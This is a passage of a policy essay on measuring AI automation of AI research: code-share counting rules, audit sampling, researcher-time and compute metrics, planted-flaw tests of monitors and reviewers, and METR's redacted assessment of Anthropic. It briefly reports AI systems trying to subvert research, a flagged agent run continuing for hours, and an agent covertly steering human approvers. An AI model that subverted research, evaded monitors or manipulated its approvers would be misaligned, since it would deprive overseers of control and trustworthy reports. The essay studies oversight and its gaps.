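Under the least ambitious option, each government would collect the share of AI-written code from its leading laboratories and give the figures to the other side, perhaps twice a year, with no agreed consequences. A false alarm would do little harm as long as both sides kept to those terms. The main risk is political, since someone who already favours confrontation could quote a high figure as proof that the rival is about to win.

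A missed alarm could be worse, because a government might become complacent if the other declares a low share. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987, and the Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret weapons programme. A government that receives declarations of code share shouldn't cut back on other ways of finding out how far the other has automated its research.

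The best objection is that adopting this figure may keep governments from adopting a useful one. After spending two years agreeing on how to count lines of code, officials may be reluctant to start again with a figure that measures decisions. Governments would also be asking companies for the figure that is easiest to adjust, and might learn less from the companies' declarations than from news reports.

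I think the arguments in favour are somewhat stronger. A declaration without consequences gives laboratories less reason to conceal their figures, so their reports are more likely to fall in the honest half of the table. Each government would have to set up an office that can get information from its own laboratories, but Triolo thinks both need something similar for incidents anyway. McGuire, who expects little from the talks in general, accepts that dialogue could help build confidence. Declarations also conflict less with Trump's opposition to global rules than a binding threshold would.

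Regular declarations could eventually make silence more informative as well. If most laboratories declared a figure every six months and outsiders could check it, a laboratory that stopped would stand out in a way it doesn't now. Milgrom's reasoning would begin to apply only once those checks existed.

One government would have to share figures first, and the United States could do so while revealing very little, because Anthropic and Google have already published the share of their code written by AI. It could also explain what each company counts, which is much less widely known, and ask China for the same information about one Chinese laboratory. The United States would lose almost nothing if China refused. If China agreed, American officials would have their first official figure from a Chinese laboratory, along with the rule used to calculate it.

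## What would make a reported figure worth relying on?

A government that receives the counting rule along with a figure can tell whether 90% refers to drafted lines or merged ones. It still can't tell whether the company followed the rule, whether the code was useful, or who decided it should be written. Companies could fix some of these faults with little effort, but others come from counting code at all, and only a different measure would remove them.

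### Repairing the code share

For the team that merged 1,000 lines in a week, AI's share was anywhere from 40% to 72% depending on the counting rule. Publishing the rule takes almost no effort and lets readers know which of those figures they have. To compare laboratories, readers also need them all to use the same rule. One option is to report the share of merged lines that an AI wrote and nobody changed before the merge, and to report edited drafts separately.

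A fixed denominator would stop companies from choosing the total that suits their audience, but they could still change what they count as AI-written. The laboratory that could show investors 90% and an inspector 45% left 1,000 generated lines out of the investors' total and kept them in the inspector's. If it had used all 10,000 lines both times, the investors' figure would have fallen only to 81%. Most of the gap came from different definitions of AI-written code, so the denominator and the definition have to be fixed together. A company that needs to change its rule later can publish figures under both the old and new rules for a few months. If Google had done this, outsiders would know how much of its rise from 50% to 75% came from a change in counting.

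Neither fix stops a team from padding its code with needless tests. Counting only the lines still in use three months after the merge would help a little, but needless tests often stay in the code because nobody deletes them.

Separate figures for research code and product code would prevent dilution, in which a laboratory with fully automated research reports a company-wide share of 37%. The boundary is hard to draw because the same program might both schedule training runs and serve customers, and a company could classify it as either. Experimental scripts that nobody merges would also need their own count.

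Better labels would make all these counts more accurate. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code that Cursor, which makes a code editor, proposed in 2026. Recording authorship as code is written avoids having to match the code to agents' sessions weeks later. If many toolmakers adopted the same standard, it would also cover teams that use several tools. But people could still remove the labels or retype the code. Labels would be more useful if they linked each line to the request behind it, so that readers could distinguish "fix the crash" from "make line 40 skip empty files".

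An outside auditor could catch an invented figure with little work. Suppose a company claims that AI wrote 90% of the lines it merged last month. The auditor picks 400 of those lines at random and traces each one to the AI session or human typing that produced it. If the claim is true, she should find about 360 AI-written lines, and about 95% of such samples would contain between 348 and 372. If the true share is 45%, she should find about 180.

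This works only if she draws from a complete list of repositories and the logs are genuine. She could check the list against the payroll, since a research team with no merged code for a month is probably using a repository that isn't listed. Catching people who retype AI-written code would be harder, though a sample of editor logs might show someone typing 200 lines without a mistake or a pause.

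With all of these repairs, a government could be fairly sure that AI drafted, say, 93% of a laboratory's merged research code, but it still wouldn't know whether people had directed every step. The repairs would be most useful at laboratories with low shares, because a complete and honestly reported low figure can rule out full automation.

### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues designed their metrics around what a government or company would need to know. Some track how far research is automated, and others track how fast AI is progressing and whether safety research is keeping up. The rest concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing more work than people can read, or narrow it by helping them read it.

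Five of the metrics come from experiments, such as comparing AI systems with people and with mixed teams on research tasks. Two come from staff surveys. Three describe daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four cover headcount, computing power use, spending, and the actions AI may take with or without approval.

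The record of researchers' time comes closest to measuring what the code share leaves out. Software on each researcher's computer would classify the activity on the screen, for example as debugging, analysing results, prompting an agent or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code at each of two laboratories. Researchers at the first spend 15 hours a week reviewing agents' work and 10 designing experiments. Researchers at the second spend 2 hours reviewing, 1 designing experiments and the rest of the week in meetings. The second laboratory has probably handed over much more of its research to AI, but the code share would not show this.

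Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. Review time could later fall, either because agents need less supervision or because people stop supervising them properly. Software that tracks this work by watching people's screens misses ideas they have away from their desks, and staff may object to it.

Another kind of evidence is how much computing power a company uses for internal inference, which means running finished models for its own staff, compared with how much it uses to serve customers. Suppose a company uses 30 units to serve customers and 5 to run its own agents, and a year later uses 60 and 20. Overall growth would have doubled both, but the agents' use quadrupled, so it rose from a sixth of customer use to a third. The ratio would also rise if customers left, and a more efficient model could do the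 same work with less computing power.

Total computing use is hard to fake because chips and electricity are expensive, but the split between uses is easier to manipulate. A laboratory could run its agents through the service it sells to customers and record the use as external. Companies will also resist publishing the figures because they would show competitors how many resources a company has and how well it uses them. In 2024, many stopped disclosing the computing power used for their largest training runs.

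The capital share of research spending needs only accounting data:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending

If a company spends $6 billion on computing for research, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 60%. If it doubles its spending on computing and changes nothing else, the share rises to 75%. This could be because agents are now doing work that new staff would have done, because the company paid for one much larger training run, or because chips doubled in price. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share alongside the distribution of computing use, which would show whether the extra money went to agents or to training. The capital share would also have little room to rise at a company that already spends many times more on computing than on staff, much as Anthropic's code share has little room left to rise.

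Most of these metrics register automation only after it has happened, and they might change very little at the most important moment. Chan and colleagues point out that if people set the direction of research and AI does everything else, then automating the setting of direction could speed up progress dramatically while barely affecting the metrics.

Staff surveys are among the cheapest of the fourteen, and probably the easiest to misread. Anthropic relied partly on one in its February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Surveys are still useful for learning which tasks people have stopped doing themselves,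 since that doesn't require anyone to guess a multiple.

### Measuring review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They think companies have nearly finished delegating the work, so the code share and other measures of volume are saturated or soon will be. They propose measuring how far companies have delegated reviewing and decision-making.

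To test review, an assessor would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' normal output and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors catch 160 of 200 planted flaws and the reviewers catch 10 of the other 40, the miss rate is 15%. American airports already test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto live X-ray images. Reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual, so the true miss rate is probably higher. A company that planted its own flaws could also choose ones that are easy to catch.

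The miss rate measures how well the checking works, not how much of it people do. A laboratory with no human reviewers would also have a 15% miss rate if its monitors caught 170 of the 200 flaws. A government worried about full automation should therefore ask how many of the flaws people caught.

People already see very little of what agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' sessions a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most about 0.0001% of agents' activity on the company's most-used internal platform. (The figure covers checks for dangerous behaviour and leaves out ordinary code review.)

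They would also measure how long a problem takes to handle, from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At 50 transcripts a week, staff would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

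For decisions, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to rate the automation level of each type of research task, instead of publishing one average as Anthropic has, and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A second measure is how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. An auditor could look up that limit in the software that allocates the machines, so it depends less on judgement than an automation level does.

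Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and report any that an AI made anyway. But formal approval may not mean much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They therefore suggest planting bad proposals and counting how many the human approvers reject.

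The table compares the main candidates. Its cost and sensitivity ratings follow Chan and colleagues for the metrics they cover. The other entries, including the whole manipulation column, are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Commercial sensitivity | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Low, since many firms already log it | Low, since firms publish it willingly | Easy: change the definition, pad the code or retype it |
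| Researchers' time | Moderate: needs software and staff consent | Low to moderate | Moderate: reclassify activities |
| Distribution of computing use | Low to moderate | High | Total hard to fake, split much easier |
| Capital share of research spending | Low | Moderate | Fairly hard, though costs can move between research and products |
| Staff surveys | Low | Low | Easy: choose the wording and the respondents |
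| Automation level by type of task | Moderate | Moderate to high | Fairly easy: the line between levels is a matter of judgement |
| Planted flaws that nobody catches | High | High | Moderate: plant easy flaws or warn the reviewers |
| Time to review and fix problems | Moderate | High | Moderate: close flags without reading them properly |
| Computing power agents can spend freely | Low | High | Moderate: require approvals that nobody ever refuses |
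| Bad proposals that people reject | Moderate | High | Moderate: make the proposals obviously bad |

Companies tend to be least willing to publish the measures that are hardest to manipulate. This is a reason to favour confidential reporting, which Chan and colleagues recommend governments set up, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Those totals wouldn't help a government that wants to know about one laboratory, though.

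### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Someone also has to check the numbers. The best test of that so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee survey results. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

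METR measured the pace of progress rather than how much of the research AI does. It compared how fast the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

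The estimate depends a lot on the method. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. A state that set its threshold at a doubling of the pace could use these numbers to argue either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it hadn't. METR's staff had some disagreements of their own, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

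The assessment gives another reason to be careful with surveys. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If everyone at the company were 12 times as productive, AI progress would be nearly three times as fast under the formula that Redwood Research uses for labour and computing power. This can only be compared roughly with METR's 1.9, because only some staff used that model and the earlier period also had some help from AI. But the difference suggests that the staff overestimated how much AI helped them, as developers in METR's first trial did.

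Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks but left in METR's conclusion that no significant bottleneck was visible. So readers have to take one of the most important findings on trust. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

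Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to a second outside assessor in confidence.

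Governments should copy the part of the arrangement that let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it, so the company couldn't remove evidence without readers finding out. METR also published criticism that was unflattering to Anthropic. Its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

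Another government might still not trust the assessor. NDTV reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic also invited METR in, and a company can decline to invite an assessor back. Officials in Beijing would have little reason to treat a nonprofit in Berkeley as neutral. They would probably want their own assessor or a joint team, and Anthropic would probably be even less willing to show either one its unredacted evidence.

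### What the law requires

California asks more than most governments about what happens inside AI companies, but Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific information about the delegation of research to AI. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and report their assessments of that risk to the state. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and sets civil penalties for companies that don't comply.

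Under the version of the act that a California Assembly committee analysed in September 2025, a developer must also report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, and employees who report certain risks have legal protection. That protection could encourage an engineer to expose a false figure if the figure concealed one of those risks. It would be less help to an engineer who only thought that the method behind the 45% figure was misleading.

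A second Californian law, SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, may help with checking reported figures. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). An earlier analysis for the California Assembly describes these organisations as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system goes beyond the minimum legal requirements. They would be a natural choice for sampling repositories or planting flaws, but companies would have to give them access to far more than a finished model.

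The most relevant proposal came on 16 November 2026, when the California Government Operations Agency sent the governor a report on strengthening the state's AI laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the report recommended requiring companies to report automation levels much as Anthropic had done voluntarily. This is only a recommendation, and a mandatory average could hide as much as a voluntary one. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draft a more detailed standard quickly. Companies would then report against it in confidence, and independent assessors would check their submissions.

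A standard like this would also give American negotiators something definite to offer. But the reports would belong to the American authorities, and a foreign government would see only what they chose to share.

### What outsiders can check without permission

Some information is available whether or not a company cooperates. Chan and colleagues think third parties could begin by using sources such as LinkedIn to estimate how many researchers each company has, and companies' spending to estimate how they distribute their computing use. The spending figures are too coarse to separate the computing used by an agent writing code from that used by an experiment the agent launched. LinkedIn is much less useful for Chinese laboratories, since few people in China use it.

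Even good estimates would be hard to interpret. If a laboratory's computing power triples while its research staff stays the same size, agents may be doing work that new hires would otherwise have done, or the laboratory may just be training larger models. A growing staff wouldn't rule out automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, as long as some part of the work still needs people, so a company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before its research was fully automated.

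A foreign government can also test the models that a company releases and track how fast they improve. This doesn't depend on what the company reports, but it misses the models that do the most to speed up research. METR's assessment covered several models that Anthropic had trained since the summer but not released. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anyone relying on released models would therefore learn of an acceleration months late. They would also need an inspector or a spy inside the laboratory to find out who was choosing the experiments.
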